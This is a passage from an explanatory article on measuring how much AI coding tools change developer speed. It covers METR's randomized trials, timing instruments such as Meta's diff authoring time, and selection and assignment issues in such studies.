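Before the issues were randomly assigned, the developers expected those that ended up in the AI group to take about 9% longer than the others if done without AI. The AI group therefore had somewhat harder work, and the regression adjusts for this.

A 9% gap between the groups is not unusual (p = 0.28), and Becker and colleagues reasonably treat this as a sign that the randomization worked. But the gap is about half the size of the effect they were looking for, so a trial can pass its balance check and still need to correct for task difficulty.

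Dividing 1.34 by 1.09 gives about 1.23, so this crude adjustment for the forecasts explains most of the difference between 1.34 and 1.19. The rest is probably because the logarithms give very long issues less weight than a plain average does. The median forecast was almost identical in the two groups, which suggests that the extra difficulty came from a few large issues in the AI group, like the nasty bug in the example.

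The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.59 for issues without AI and 0.64 for issues with it, so the forecasts account for 35% to 41% of the variation in actual times (the square of the correlation). If the logarithms of the times correlate about as well, correcting for the forecasts, which take a minute each to collect, makes the estimate as precise as it would be with about 60% more issues and no correction.

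The same developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but on average they took longer with it. They were better at predicting which issues it would help with. AI didn't slow them down on the third of issues where they forecast the largest savings (at least 33%).

### How solid the slowdown is

Becker and colleagues found a slowdown in every alternative analysis they tried, including regressions without the difficulty term and with a separate baseline for each developer. Developers failed to finish 13 assigned issues, seven without AI and six with it. Among developers who finished all their issues, the slowdown was 21%.

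Developers dropped another 24 issues on purpose, 11 of them because the work had turned out to be too hard. This is a more serious worry because, if developers gave up on hard issues more readily without AI, the no-AI group would have lost its slowest cases and looked faster than it was. The developers said that AI had nothing to do with these decisions, and the researchers agreed after reviewing the dropped issues. But these judgments were made after the fact, and 24 is large relative to 246.

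Developers could also choose the order of their issues after random assignment. If they did the no-AI issues while fresh and left the AI issues for the evening, AI would look slower than it was. Nobody reported doing this, but the researchers couldn't rule it out.

The trial measured the effect of allowing AI, which differs from the effect of using it. In the screen recordings that the researchers checked, developers used no AI on about 16% of the issues where it was allowed, and used it on 3 of the 54 issues where it wasn't. If allowing AI changes how long an issue takes only when developers use it, and using it has the same proportional effect on every issue, then using AI made an issue take about 25% longer.

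The trial's weakest point is that its 246 issues came from just 16 developers. Three quarters of them were slower with AI when the effect was estimated for each developer separately. Treating the developers as a random sample when calculating the uncertainty gives a somewhat wider interval. The narrower interval starts at a 2% slowdown, so it wouldn't take much widening to include no effect. The trial is good evidence against a large average speed-up in this setting, but only moderate evidence for a slowdown.

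### Why AI may have slowed these developers

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and nothing clear on the remaining ten.

The other explanations depend on the developers being over-optimistic about AI. They were free to ignore it, so a useless tool should barely have slowed them down. But they expected it to save time, and still believed after the trial that it had, so they presumably kept using it even where it slowed them down.

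The developers also knew their code extremely well. In the second half of the trial, they rated each issue in advance on their experience with that type of task and how much they would need to look things up. The slowdown was larger on familiar issues and on those that needed little looking up. By contrast, a developer who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain steps, such as saving a commit) thought a task involving them would have taken three more hours without AI.

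The AI had more trouble because the projects were large and old. Developers said it edited unrelated parts of a file and, during one large restructuring, seemed to introduce as many errors as it fixed.

AI was also unreliable in general. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to clean up AI code. One spent at least an hour trying to use AI to solve an issue, then threw everything away and wrote the fix by hand.

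The last of the five is unwritten knowledge. A maintainer knows, for example, that one odd-looking line has to stay because some users still depend on old behaviour. The AI didn't have that information, and the developers found it hard to supply.

These explanations are plausible, but the trial can't separate their effects. All 16 developers were experts in big, old projects, so familiarity, size and unwritten knowledge occurred together. The subgroup comparisons are also sensitive to small changes in the data. At first, only one developer was recorded as having more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, and AI appeared to speed up that developer by roughly 25%. A second developer then reported having misstated their experience, which put them in the same group. With both included, the speed-up was roughly zero.

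### What the result covers

Becker and colleagues list several conclusions that their trial doesn't support. It doesn't show that AI slows down most developers, because its 16 developers weren't a representative sample of the profession, and the results are compatible with large speed-ups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. It didn't test work other than software. It also leaves open whether the same developers would have gained from using the same tools better, for example with more practice or with many AI attempts at each issue.

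The researchers also did not expect the result to last. In their early tests, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a fix in some of these projects without human help, but they left out documentation and tests or broke the style rules. Closing that gap would not require a very different kind of tool.

METR's Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) wrote in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, though the researchers considered the data from their follow-up study unreliable. Similarly, the participant who kept daunting tasks off the list found a slowdown believable in February 2025 but much harder to accept with the models released a few months later. The 19% slowdown is best read as a measurement of experts using Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 on code they knew very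 well.

### Sizing work items without a trial

Most teams will never run anything like this, but their work items also vary in size, so counting them isn't enough. Shore (2026) notes in *Are You Getting Your Money's Worth from AI?* that an engineer can make a pull request of ten lines or ten thousand. People used to be fairly consistent about the size, but AI has changed that.

Shore starts with a simpler method, dividing each item's actual time by its estimate and comparing a team's ratios with its own earlier ones. The estimates can be inaccurate as long as the team's estimating habits don't change. If they don't, a team that used to take three times its estimates and now takes 1.5 times has become twice as fast.

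Taking logarithms of the ratio of actual to estimated time gives log T − log T̂ = α + β·AI + ε, which is METR's regression with δ fixed at 1. If δ were really 0.7 (an invented value), items with twice the estimate would have ratios about 19% lower. A team that moved to items with twice the estimate when it adopted AI would then seem to have saved about 19% of its time, even if AI had no effect. Comparing only items with similar estimates avoids this error.

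Estimates are also rarely consistent from one item to the next. Shore plots 112 tasks from the makers of the video game *Star Citizen*, who published their internal estimates along with the actual times. Only two tasks took less time than estimated, and around one in six took exactly the estimated time, which Shore takes as a sign that work expands to fill the time available. This hides speed-ups, because a developer who finishes early with AI may keep polishing until the estimated time runs out. Shore therefore compares the whole distribution of ratios between actual and estimated time with and without AI, since a few items are too few to show a speed-up.

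A bigger problem is that developers adjust their estimates as they get used to AI. Suppose a developer once estimated four hours for a job that took eight. With AI, the developer estimates two hours for a similar job and takes four. The ratio of actual to estimated time is 2 in both cases, so it doesn't show that the developer's speed has doubled. Enlighten Designs' *Does AI Make Software Delivery Faster?* concludes from the firm's own delivery data that the measurable benefit of AI was lower risk and less variation, with little gain in speed. That may be right, but a firm whose developers had begun to allow for AI in their estimates would measure little gain even if they were working faster.

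A team should estimate how long each task would take without AI, and record the estimate before anyone decides whether to use AI on it. These estimates will get harder to make as fewer developers remember how long tasks take without AI.

Estimates don't correct for the other changes that tend to happen when teams adopt AI. Shore's full method therefore uses the same improved process with and without AI and randomly chooses which items get AI, which makes it a randomized trial. It is inexpensive because people keep doing their normal work. A team that doesn't want to toss coins could instead use AI on even-numbered issues, provided nobody picks issues by number.

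Estimating each task's manual time before randomizing can work even with one developer. In *Agentic coding*, a developer studied their own work on 52 tasks between October 2025 and March 2026, estimating the manual time for each and then using a random number to assign it to an agent or to mostly manual work. The agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and cheap model, made no difference to the developer's speed.

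But if ratios vary about as much as METR's issues did after the correction for forecasts, a trial of 52 tasks, with 26 in each group, would reliably detect a time saving only if it were more than a third. Detecting a saving of 20% would take roughly 120 tasks in each group, by the same rule of thumb as before (16 × (0.6 ÷ 0.22)²). Eight developers who each finish five tasks a week would complete all 240 in about six weeks.

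## What the clock records

The calculations so far have treated the time for each task as known, but two ways of recording it can give very different numbers for the same work, usually because they measure different kinds of time. Elapsed time runs from the start of a task to its end, including waiting, while attention time is the minutes a person spends on it. The two are nearly equal when a developer fixes a bug by hand in one sitting. The difference grows when the developer has to wait for a reviewer, and it grows much more when an agent does the work.

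### Stopwatches and editor logs

Timing is simplest in a laboratory trial. In Peng's trial, the clock ran until the tests passed, so the recorded time included thinking, reading and breaks such as lunch. Breaks are mostly noise unless the tool changes how often people take them. But a stopwatch is little use in an ordinary working week, when people put a task down on Tuesday and pick it up on Thursday.

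Editor telemetry, the editor's automatic log of its own use, handles interruptions better, and Google's trial relied on it. It takes no effort from the developer, but it misses conversations with colleagues and work done on paper. It can also show a false time saving. If a developer starts pasting code into a chatbot in the browser, that work happens outside the editor, so the log will show a shorter task even if the whole job takes as long as before.

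Outside the laboratory, the harder problem is deciding which task each minute belongs to. *Understanding What Software Engineers Are Working on* describes how Facebook, now Meta, tried to solve it in 2020. The system divided each engineer's day into ten-minute windows and estimated, for each window, how likely the engineer was to be working on each of their recent changes. Some evidence was nearly certain, such as submitting a new version of a change, and some was indirect, such as a word in an internal tool's web address that often appeared alongside a particular change. The system relied on indirect evidence far more often. On a sample day, for one group of employees, the near-certain evidence covered about 130,000 windows, while word matches strong enough to pass the system's threshold covered about 734,000.

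### Meta's diff authoring time

Meta later built a narrower and more reliable measure. Beller, Park and colleagues (2025), in *What’s DAT?*, describe diff authoring time (DAT), the time that an engineer actively spends on one diff, or pull request. It works like this:

1. The computer's operating system records which program is in front and whether anyone is typing or moving the mouse. Long pauses don't count.
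2. The version control system, which stores every saved version of the code, records each commit.
3. The software assigns each stretch of work in the editor to the next commit, since whatever the engineer changed in that stretch ends up there.
4. Each commit belongs to a diff, so the stretches add up to a time for the diff.
5. A further rule adds the few minutes before a matched stretch if the engineer spent them in a coding tool that knows nothing about commits, such as a separate terminal window.

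If an engineer edits from 10:00 to 10:40, goes for coffee, edits again from 10:55 to 11:10 and commits, the diff gets about 55 minutes. If the engineer then works on another diff until 11:30, those 20 minutes go to the other diff. One person's times never overlap, so a day's total can't exceed 24 hours, which is a useful check on the software.

Meta's researchers tested the measure by recording the screens of engineers working on about 20 diffs and comparing the software's times, second by second, with a human transcript. Accuracy averaged over 90%. Where the two disagreed, the video often showed that the software was right, because engineers switched windows faster than the observers could note it down. Meta also asked engineers how long each diff had taken when it shipped, and collected answers for 968 diffs. Their answers were slightly higher than the measured times throughout the range,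 as one would expect of a measure that leaves out all work away from the computer. Beller and colleagues treat the measured time as a lower bound.

The average diff takes about 50 minutes by this measure, according to the trade publication LeadDev. The measure can detect effects as small as those that matter for coding assistants. When Meta gave part of its code a stricter testing tool, which reports certain mistakes while the engineer is still typing, about 10,000 diffs over three weeks were enough to show 14% less authoring time. Beller and colleagues point out that a company could also swap the model behind an AI tool for some diffs without engineers really noticing. In a trial that bans AI for some tasks, engineers know which tasks those are.

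Diff authoring time can mislead in AI studies, though, because it leaves out work that never becomes part of a diff. If the METR participant who lost an hour to a failed attempt with AI had committed that attempt on a branch and abandoned the branch, the hour would not have been counted and AI would have looked better than it was. The measured time is also too short when engineers write code in an unsupported editor and paste it in, and pasting code from a chatbot would presumably have the same effect.

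### Timestamps

Most companies have nothing like Meta's system, but all of them have timestamps on commits, pull requests and tickets (entries in a team's task list), going back years for every developer. These timestamps are the cheapest source of timing data, and often the only one available for studying thousands of people.

A measurement between two timestamps includes all elapsed time, even nights and weekends. Meta (2022) found that in early 2021 the median diff spent a few hours in review, and the slowest quarter took up to a day longer. Review alone takes several times as long as the 50 minutes of authoring.

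*No Silver Bullets* (Flournoy, Lee and Wu, 2025) measured how much cycle time, the time from a ticket's creation to its completion, varies. It used 55,619 observations from 2022, covering 11,398 people in 216 organizations. The statistical model separated differences between people from changes over time in each person's own record, and estimated how cycle time was related to the number of days a week people spent coding, the number of pull requests they merged and how much they collaborated. The relationships ran in the expected directions but were modest, and a great deal of variation remained both between people and within each person's record.

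Flournoy and colleagues concluded that a single observation gives little information about how a person typically performs. Their data contain about five observations per person, and a manager who compares a developer's cycle time before and after an AI tool arrives may have only two. Cycle time also varies widely on its own, and since most of that year's work was done without AI, the variation existed before the tools.

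Large samples reduce noise, which let the study estimate small effects precisely, but they don't correct for a change in what the timestamps measure. If a developer lets an agent try an idea and opens a ticket only when the attempt works, the cycle time will be minutes for a job that used to be recorded as taking days.

Coding agents' own timestamps are no easier to interpret, and the length of a session is nearly useless as a measure of work. In session logs published by SyFI TraceLab at the University of Washington, the average session lasts 7.5 hours, but for 6.8 of those hours the agent is waiting for the person's next message, which the lab calls "human thinking". Half of these gaps last less than 1.4 minutes, but one in a hundred lasts more than 11 hours, and much of that time is surely sleep.

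### Developers' logs, checked against video

Participants in METR's early-2025 trial recorded their own time. Becker and colleagues told them to log only active time, both before and after review, so the trial measured something close to attention time. Two and a half hours of work spread over a week counted as two and a half hours, and a three-day wait for a reviewer followed by 20 minutes of changes counted as 20 minutes.

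Logs like these depend on honesty and memory, so METR also had developers record their screens, then recalculated the slowdown using the length of the recordings. It was 25%, compared with 24% from the logs for the same issues. That is good evidence that the logs didn't favour one condition over the other. Individual entries could still be wrong, because if everybody forgot to log a tenth of their time both with and without AI, the ratio would stay the same.

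To find out how developers spent their time, METR had people who could program watch 128 screen recordings, totaling 143 hours or about 29% of the developers' working time. They labeled each developer's activity at a resolution of about ten seconds, using 27 detailed categories that METR grouped into eight broad ones. The labelers had to judge whether a motionless screen meant the developer was thinking or had left the room. They counted a stretch that mixed reading and writing as writing if more than half of it was writing.

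METR then dropped recordings in which the developer used AI against the rules, more than a tenth of the video was broken, or the length differed from the logged time by more than 20%. This left 74 recordings totaling 84 hours, and 44 of the recordings were of issues where AI was allowed. The last filter is reasonable for describing how people spend their time, but it means the remaining recordings can't be used to check whether the logs are accurate. The sample also leans towards short jobs, since the labelers started with the shorter videos and developers often didn't record small changes after review.

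With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and a smaller share reading or searching for information. In its place came work that didn't exist before: writing prompts, waiting for the model, and reviewing its output. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's code took about 9% of the time and waiting took about 4%. Developers were also idle for a somewhat larger share of the time. Some of that is probably waiting in disguise, since one developer admitted to spending the waits on Twitter. (Another said they never waited more than about 20 seconds.)

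Slow responses explain little of the slowdown. If the recordings are typical, instant responses would have reduced the time ratio only from 1.19 to about 1.14 (1.19 × 0.96).

### One developer, three agents

How a developer logs waiting time hardly matters when waiting is 4% of the total, but it matters much more when an agent works alone for an hour and waiting takes up most of the task.

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. With an agent, it takes 10 minutes of briefing, 60 minutes of unattended running and 10 minutes of checking. A developer has three such tasks and briefs three agents one after another, which takes until minute 30. The first agent finishes at minute 70, the second at 80 and the third at 90, and the developer checks each result as it arrives. All three tasks are done at minute 100, compared with 180 minutes by hand.

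| Measure | Minutes per task | Compared with 60 by hand | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 80 | 33% slower | How long does someone wait for one particular task? |
| Calendar time per task (100 ÷ 3) | 33 | 44% less | How quickly does a list of tasks get done? |
| Attention time | 20 | 67% less | How much of the developer's time does a task use up? |

All three figures are correct. A customer waiting for one urgent fix would be better off if the developer wrote it by hand. The second figure matters to a team with a long list of bugs. The third matters to someone working out what a bug costs in salaries, provided the developer does something useful between minutes 30 and 70, when all three agents are running.

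Calendar time per task also depends on how many agents the developer runs. With one agent and nothing else to do, it is 80 minutes. With four agents, staggered so that the developer is always briefing one or checking another, a task gets finished every 20 minutes, and calendar time equals attention time. A fifth agent would add nothing, because the developer has no minutes left. (This assumes that switching between tasks costs nothing, which is generous.)

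In the SyFI TraceLab logs, half of the agents' responses take less than 26 seconds and 90% take less than five and a half minutes, so hour-long runs aren't typical of all work with agents. Few people can start another task in 26 seconds, so a developer working like this mostly waits, and attention time stays close to elapsed time. A study may well include both short responses and hour-long runs.

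Some instruments have rules for unattended time. CodeTogether's *Metrics glossary* describes a tracking product that counts time in five-minute blocks. Its "active time" counts a block once if the developer or any of their agents was active, however many were running. Its "coding time" counts a quarter of a block in which an agent ran without steering. That weight is a convention, and the right weight would be zero for a study of attention time and one for a study of elapsed time.

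METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates attention time from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January 2026. The method counts every ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message, and counts it only once if several sessions were open. This removes the overnight gaps and the double counting, but the estimate is still rough, because a two-word reply counts as ten minutes and half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing a message counts as zero.

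Here is roughly what each instrument would record for the three agent tasks in the example:

| Instrument | Minutes per task |
|---|---|
| Ticket timestamps, if all three tickets open at the start | 90 |
| Stopwatch from the start of the briefing to the end of the check | 80 |
| CodeTogether's "active time", divided by three | 33 |
| Meta's diff authoring time | 20 at most |
| METR's ten-minute windows | 10 to 20 |
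| Pull request timestamps, if the agent opens the request and the developer merges it after checking | 10 |

Diff authoring time could be below 20 if the developer briefs the agent in a program that Meta's software can't match to the diff. It could be far above 20 if the developer has only one agent and sits watching it, scrolling now and then. Beller and colleagues had something like this in mind when they wrote that slow agents might at first make the measure look worse.

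Parallel work causes even more trouble in a trial that randomly allows or forbids AI for each task. Suppose a developer may use AI for task A but not for task B, and each would take 60 minutes by hand. The developer briefs an agent on A for 10 minutes, does B by hand while the agent runs, and then checks A for 10 minutes. Both tasks are finished in 80 minutes instead of 120. But if the developer logs A from start to finish, the recorded times are 80 minutes for A and 60 for B, and AI appears to have made the work take a third longer. Logging only active time avoids this, as long as the developer remembers how many minutes went to each task. Some participants in the late-2025 follow-up told METR (2026) that they found this difficult because they often worked on something unrelated while an agent was running.

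METR's transcript analysis estimated that the seven staff members finished their Claude Code tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as an experienced engineer would have without AI. A language model estimated the time without AI, and the researcher checked its estimates against only 34 human ones, most of which were lower. The post therefore treats the range as a soft upper limit. People who ran more agents at once tended to have larger time savings. The person with the largest saving averaged at least 2.3 main agents at a time, and the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Data from seven people can't show that running agents in parallel caused the gain, but the pattern is a good reason to suspect that trials in which developers do one task at a time understate how much time agents can save. The post recommends letting participants in future trials work on several issues at once.

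### The speed-up developers thought they had

Developers can be wrong about how much time AI saves them. In METR's early-2025 trial, participants forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Their measured time had gone up by 19%.

After the trial, developers estimated the effect across all the issues as a single number, where 2 meant twice as fast and 0.5 meant twice as slow. Their estimate of a 20% time saving corresponds to 1.25 and the measured result to 0.84, so they were off by a factor of about 1.5.

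The 19% slowdown was calculated from the developers' own logs. They knew quite accurately how long each issue had taken, and the recordings support this, but they overestimated how long the work would have taken without AI. A developer who spent 119 minutes on an issue with AI and believed that AI had saved 20% was assuming the issue would have taken about 149 minutes without it. The trial's estimate is 100 minutes.

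People may judge time partly by effort. A participant told METR that working with AI "felt like less effort", and another hadn't really thought about some of the problems. A third noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, so they were getting something out of it, and an easier day may be worth a slightly longer one. If an hour of reading suggestions is less tiring than 50 minutes of hard thinking, it may also feel shorter. Developers who look at something else while the model is writing may also not count those minutes as part of the job.

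The developers also had little chance to correct themselves from experience. Each finished about 15 issues on average, about eight with AI allowed and seven without. Times varied so much, even after allowing for difficulty, that chance alone would typically throw off a comparison between one person's two groups of issues by around 30% in either direction, so even a developer with a perfect memory couldn't have detected a 19% slowdown that way.

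But chance would have made some developers too pessimistic, and as a group they were too optimistic. They could learn little from their own results, so they probably fell back on what they had believed at the start, which informed outsiders also believed. METR asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result, and on average they expected AI to cut the time by 39% and 38%, respectively.

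METR didn't test these explanations against each other, and more than one may be right. Some developers may also have answered a slightly different question. If AI led them to do a more thorough job on an issue, they may have compared their time with how long that job would have taken by hand.

In the transcript analysis, several METR staff estimated their own speed-up at the end of the working day, and all of their estimates were lower than those calculated with the language model. They knew about the earlier trial, which may have made them cautious. The factor of 1.5 comes from one group using one generation of tools, so it can't be assumed to hold for others.

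### Anthropic's survey of its own engineers

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in 2025, and *Anthropic Study* (2025) summarises the results. The engineers said they used Claude for 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it raised their productivity by 50%, up from 20%. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly says Anthropic also interviewed 53 engineers, analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts and reported 67% more pull requests per engineer per day.

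Anthropic's questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, begins with a request for the respondent's name. Engineers were therefore telling their employer, under their own names, how useful they found its main product. Nothing suggests that anyone was dishonest, but an anonymous form would have removed that doubt about these figures.

In the same questionnaire, respondents also recalled how they had worked 12 months earlier, so the increase over the year depends on memory. Someone who is impressed by the current tools may remember last year's as worse than they were. Respondents gave the share of their work that involved AI in bands of 20 percentage points, so people at 21% and 39% ticked the same box. This matters less than the reliance on memory, because such errors tend to cancel out over 132 people.

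A self-reported gain of 50% establishes little on its own. If Anthropic's engineers had overestimated their speed by the same factor as METR's participants, that figure would correspond to no gain at all (1.5 ÷ 1.5). It would be wrong to apply that correction, because Anthropic's engineers had better tools and more practice and were asked about productivity rather than time. The rise in pull requests is stronger evidence that something changed, because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory, although it doesn't measure time.

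Survey answers about AI's benefits depend on how the question is worded. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, about the gain in speed (how long the same tasks would have taken without AI) and the gain in value (how much more their work was worth). Angels Den's *The 3x is a feeling* gives the medians as 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value. A survey that asks only about "productivity" leaves each respondent to decide which of the two to report.

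The sample wasn't representative. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR paid about 70% of those who took part. According to the O'Reilly article, METR's own research staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, reported the smallest gains of any group.

### Questions that people can answer

Despite these problems, questionnaires are still worth using. Wittig and colleagues found that studies of coding assistants use as many perceived time measures as objective ones, so the field already depends heavily on questionnaires. It may need them more for studying agents. Software can record when an agent started and stopped, but often only the developer knows whether they spent the hour in between on another task, in a meeting or at lunch. Partly for this reason, METR plans to keep using questionnaires, and it expects useful results from combining carefully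 chosen questions with time-use studies, in which people record what they do during a day.

People are fairly good at saying how long something took, as Meta's survey and METR's recordings both show, but poor at saying how long it would have taken otherwise. A good questionnaire would therefore ask for minutes instead of percentages, and ask as soon as the task is finished, while it is still fresh. It would ask separately about briefing the agent, waiting with nothing else to do, and checking the result. A developer who answered these questions and noted when each task began and ended would supply all three figures for the three agent tasks above (80, 33 and 20 minutes).

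The time a task would have taken without AI has to be found another way. One option is to forecast it before the work starts, as METR did. A company could also randomly pick a small share of tasks to be done without AI, then ask the same developers how much time they think AI saved them on the rest. Comparing their answers with the measured saving would show how far to trust that group's estimates. The company would need to repeat this whenever the tools changed much.

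## Which developers and tasks enter the comparison

Random assignment supports a fair comparison only among the developers and tasks that enter a trial. Even if every task is timed correctly, the result may not hold for developers who declined to take part or tasks that were never listed. The comparison can also be biased if developers drop out after learning which group they are in, because those who leave one group may differ from those who leave the other.

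This was a modest concern while most developers didn't mind working without AI. By late 2025 many minded a great deal, which weakened METR's attempt to update its early-2025 trial.

### METR's late-2025 study

METR (2026) began the new study in August 2025 with 57 experienced open-source developers, ten of them from the original trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Together, the 57 developers supplied more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories (a repository holds one project's code and history). The procedure was much the same as before, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI.

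With AI allowed, the returning developers took 18% less time, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. The original trial found a 19% slowdown. Better tools are the obvious explanation for the returning group's different result, but selection may also contribute, because the group includes only the ten developers who agreed to come back.

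METR considers these results an unreliable signal, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers than before said they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI, even though METR paid them to work on tasks of their own choosing. The study therefore lacks the developers who expected the most from AI. They would probably have gained the most, but the early-2025 trial showed that developers can expect AI to save them a lot of time when it doesn't.

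The tasks that developers left out are a clearer problem. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. If that forecast is right, AI saves 90% of the time on such a task, but the study can't measure the saving because the task was never included.

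Other tasks dropped out of the comparison after the coin toss. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when the toss had ruled out AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the harder tasks, manual work would look faster than it is. The issues dropped in the early-2025 trial raised the same concern.

METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It believes that who took part changed mostly because developers expected more from AI, and that the lower pay probably contributed. Since the pay and the tools both changed between the two studies, the data can't separate their effects. METR judged several other problems less severe: parallel agents made work difficult to time, some developers chose different kinds of task because they had AI, and some delivered work of different quality with it, for example in how many tests they wrote.

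METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. It expects the bias to be limited, because selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks. But the missing developers probably include the heaviest users of AI, whose gains are of most interest.

### What withheld tasks can hide

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30. With AI, the 70 take 66.5 hours and the 30 take 12, for a total of 78.5 hours instead of 100, so the true saving is 21.5%.

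Now suppose the developer withholds the 30 tasks where AI helps most. The researchers randomly assign only the remaining 70 to the two conditions and measure a saving of 5%. Their analysis is correct, and recruiting more developers with the same habit would only narrow the confidence interval around 5%. If the developer withholds 15 of the 30, the researchers measure a saving of 14.7%.

More generally, if developers withhold a share *w* of their work, measured in the hours it would take without AI, and AI saves a share *k* on the tasks that enter the study and *h* on the ones that don't, the true saving is (1 − *w*)*k* + *wh*. The study measures only *k*, so it underestimates the saving by *w*(*h* − *k*), which in the example is 0.3 × (0.60 − 0.05), or 16.5 percentage points.

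To apply this to METR's study, one needs a single figure for *k*. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalyzed the data that METR published and estimated a saving of 6% across the whole sample. Here is roughly what the true saving would be under different guesses about the withheld work:

| Share of work withheld | AI saves 30% on it | AI saves 60% on it | AI saves 90% on it |
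|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 11% | 14% |
| 20% | 11% | 17% | 23% |
| 30% | 13% | 22% | 31% |

METR's survey doesn't show which row of the table is right, because it reports the share of developers who withheld tasks, not the fraction of tasks each one withheld. The table also leaves out developers who refused to take part.

TFD tried to adjust for both kinds of selection and estimated a saving of about 20%. AI saved 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast a saving of at least an hour and 5% on the rest, a gap of 7 points. The largest estimated saving for any one developer was 25%. The calculation assumes that the study is missing half of the tasks and half of the developers, that AI saves 7 points more on the missing tasks, and that the missing developers all save as much as the top one.

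With rounded numbers, the steps are as follows:

1. For the developers in the study, average the measured 6% with 13% for their missing tasks. This gives 9.5%.
2. For the missing developers, average 25% with 32% for their missing tasks. This gives 28.5%.
3. Average the two groups, which gives 19%, close to TFD's 20%.

Some of these assumptions favor AI. Half is a lot, given that METR thinks selection affects only a minority of tasks and developers. The top developer's 25% is partly luck, as the highest of many noisy estimates usually is, although TFD's model pulls extreme estimates towards the average. TFD also chose the one-hour threshold with a large gap in mind. But the assumption about the missing tasks is cautious. A gap of 7 points is tiny compared with the time saving expected by the developer who thought they would finish in two hours instead of 20.

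TFD presents the figure as the result of a rough exercise that can't truly correct for selection, not as a best guess. The exercise shows that a saving of around 20% is compatible with METR's data, but so are savings well above and below that.

### Assigning tasks, developers or teams

Developers withheld tasks because METR decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI. If METR instead randomly assigned each developer to use AI for every task or for none, developers would have no reason to withhold particular tasks. But they would have more reason to refuse to take part, since half of them would have to give up AI altogether. METR lists this design among its options and notes another disadvantage, lower statistical power (the chance of detecting an effect that exists).

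Assigning developers rather than tasks to work with or without AI can greatly reduce statistical power. Suppose 57 developers do 14 tasks each (798 in total), and task times have a standard deviation of 0.6 on the logarithmic scale after correction for forecasts, as in the early-2025 trial. Assigning by task gives a standard error of about 2 × 0.6 ÷ √798, or 0.04. Suppose some developers are also consistently slower than others relative to their forecasts, with a standard deviation of 0.4 (an invented figure). These differences cancel out if each developer works both with and without AI, but if each works only one way, they raise the standard error to 2 × √((0.4² + 0.6²/14) ÷ 57), or 0.11.

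A study can reliably detect effects of about 2.8 standard errors or more. With these numbers, assigning by task would reliably detect a saving of 11%, while assigning by developer would detect only savings of 27% or more. Assigning by developer would need about seven times as many developers to be as precise, though the gap is smaller if AI helps some developers much more than others. Researchers can recover some of the lost precision by measuring each developer's output before the trial and analyzing the change.

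Assigning by developer also brings in spillover, which is any effect of the tool on people who don't have it. A developer with AI may pass on tips or code to a teammate without it, which makes the tool look less useful than it is. Developers with AI may also open more pull requests, which teammates without it may lose time reviewing, and this makes the tool look more useful than it is. Assigning whole teams keeps most spillover inside one group. METR's open-source developers were spread over 143 repositories, so they probably affected one another very little.

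But teammates resemble one another, so ten people from one team give less information than ten people from ten teams. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, describe an experiment at Microsoft that assigned 616 developers individually and another 1,130 by team, with an average of 6.2 people per team. If differences between teams accounted for a tenth of the variation in output (again an invented figure), the variance of the estimated effect would grow by a factor of 1 + 5.2 × 0.1, or 1.52. The 1,130 developers would then give about as much information as 740 assigned individually.

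The Microsoft experiment is one of three that Cui and colleagues analyzed. The companies ran the experiments in 2022 and 2023 to decide whether to buy GitHub Copilot, and later shared the data.

| | Microsoft | Accenture | Electronics manufacturer (unnamed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers analyzed | 1,521 | 316 | 3,030 |
| What chance decided | Who got access, by person or by team | Who got access, by person | When each team got access |
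| Encouragement | Emails | Emails, training and managers' support | None beyond the invitation |
| Longest gap in access | About eight months | Five months | Six weeks |
| Extra pull requests among users (standard error) | 27% (13) | 18% (19) | 54% (43) |

At first, developers mostly kept to their randomly assigned groups. Only ten developers in Microsoft's control group (the people without access) got Copilot before the company lifted the restriction, and only one did at Accenture. But Microsoft had to end its experiment early, in April 2023, because people in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and were asking for access. A no-AI control group is therefore easiest to maintain while the tool is unimpressive. METR had the same difficulty two and a half years later, with much better tools and volunteers who could say no.

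### Being offered a tool and using it

An employer can offer a tool to randomly chosen staff, but some of them will ignore it. Suppose a company offers an assistant to 100 developers and withholds it from another 100. Half of those with the offer use it, and each user finishes 20% more tasks. The average for the whole group with the offer rises by 10%, which is the effect of the offer. Dividing that by the share who took it up gives 10 ÷ 0.5, or 20%, which is the effect of use. (Economists call these the "intention-to-treat" effect and the "local average treatment effect".)

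The division keeps the two randomly formed groups whole. Comparing users with everyone else would be simpler but less reliable, because users chose to use the tool and may be keener, busier or newer than the others.

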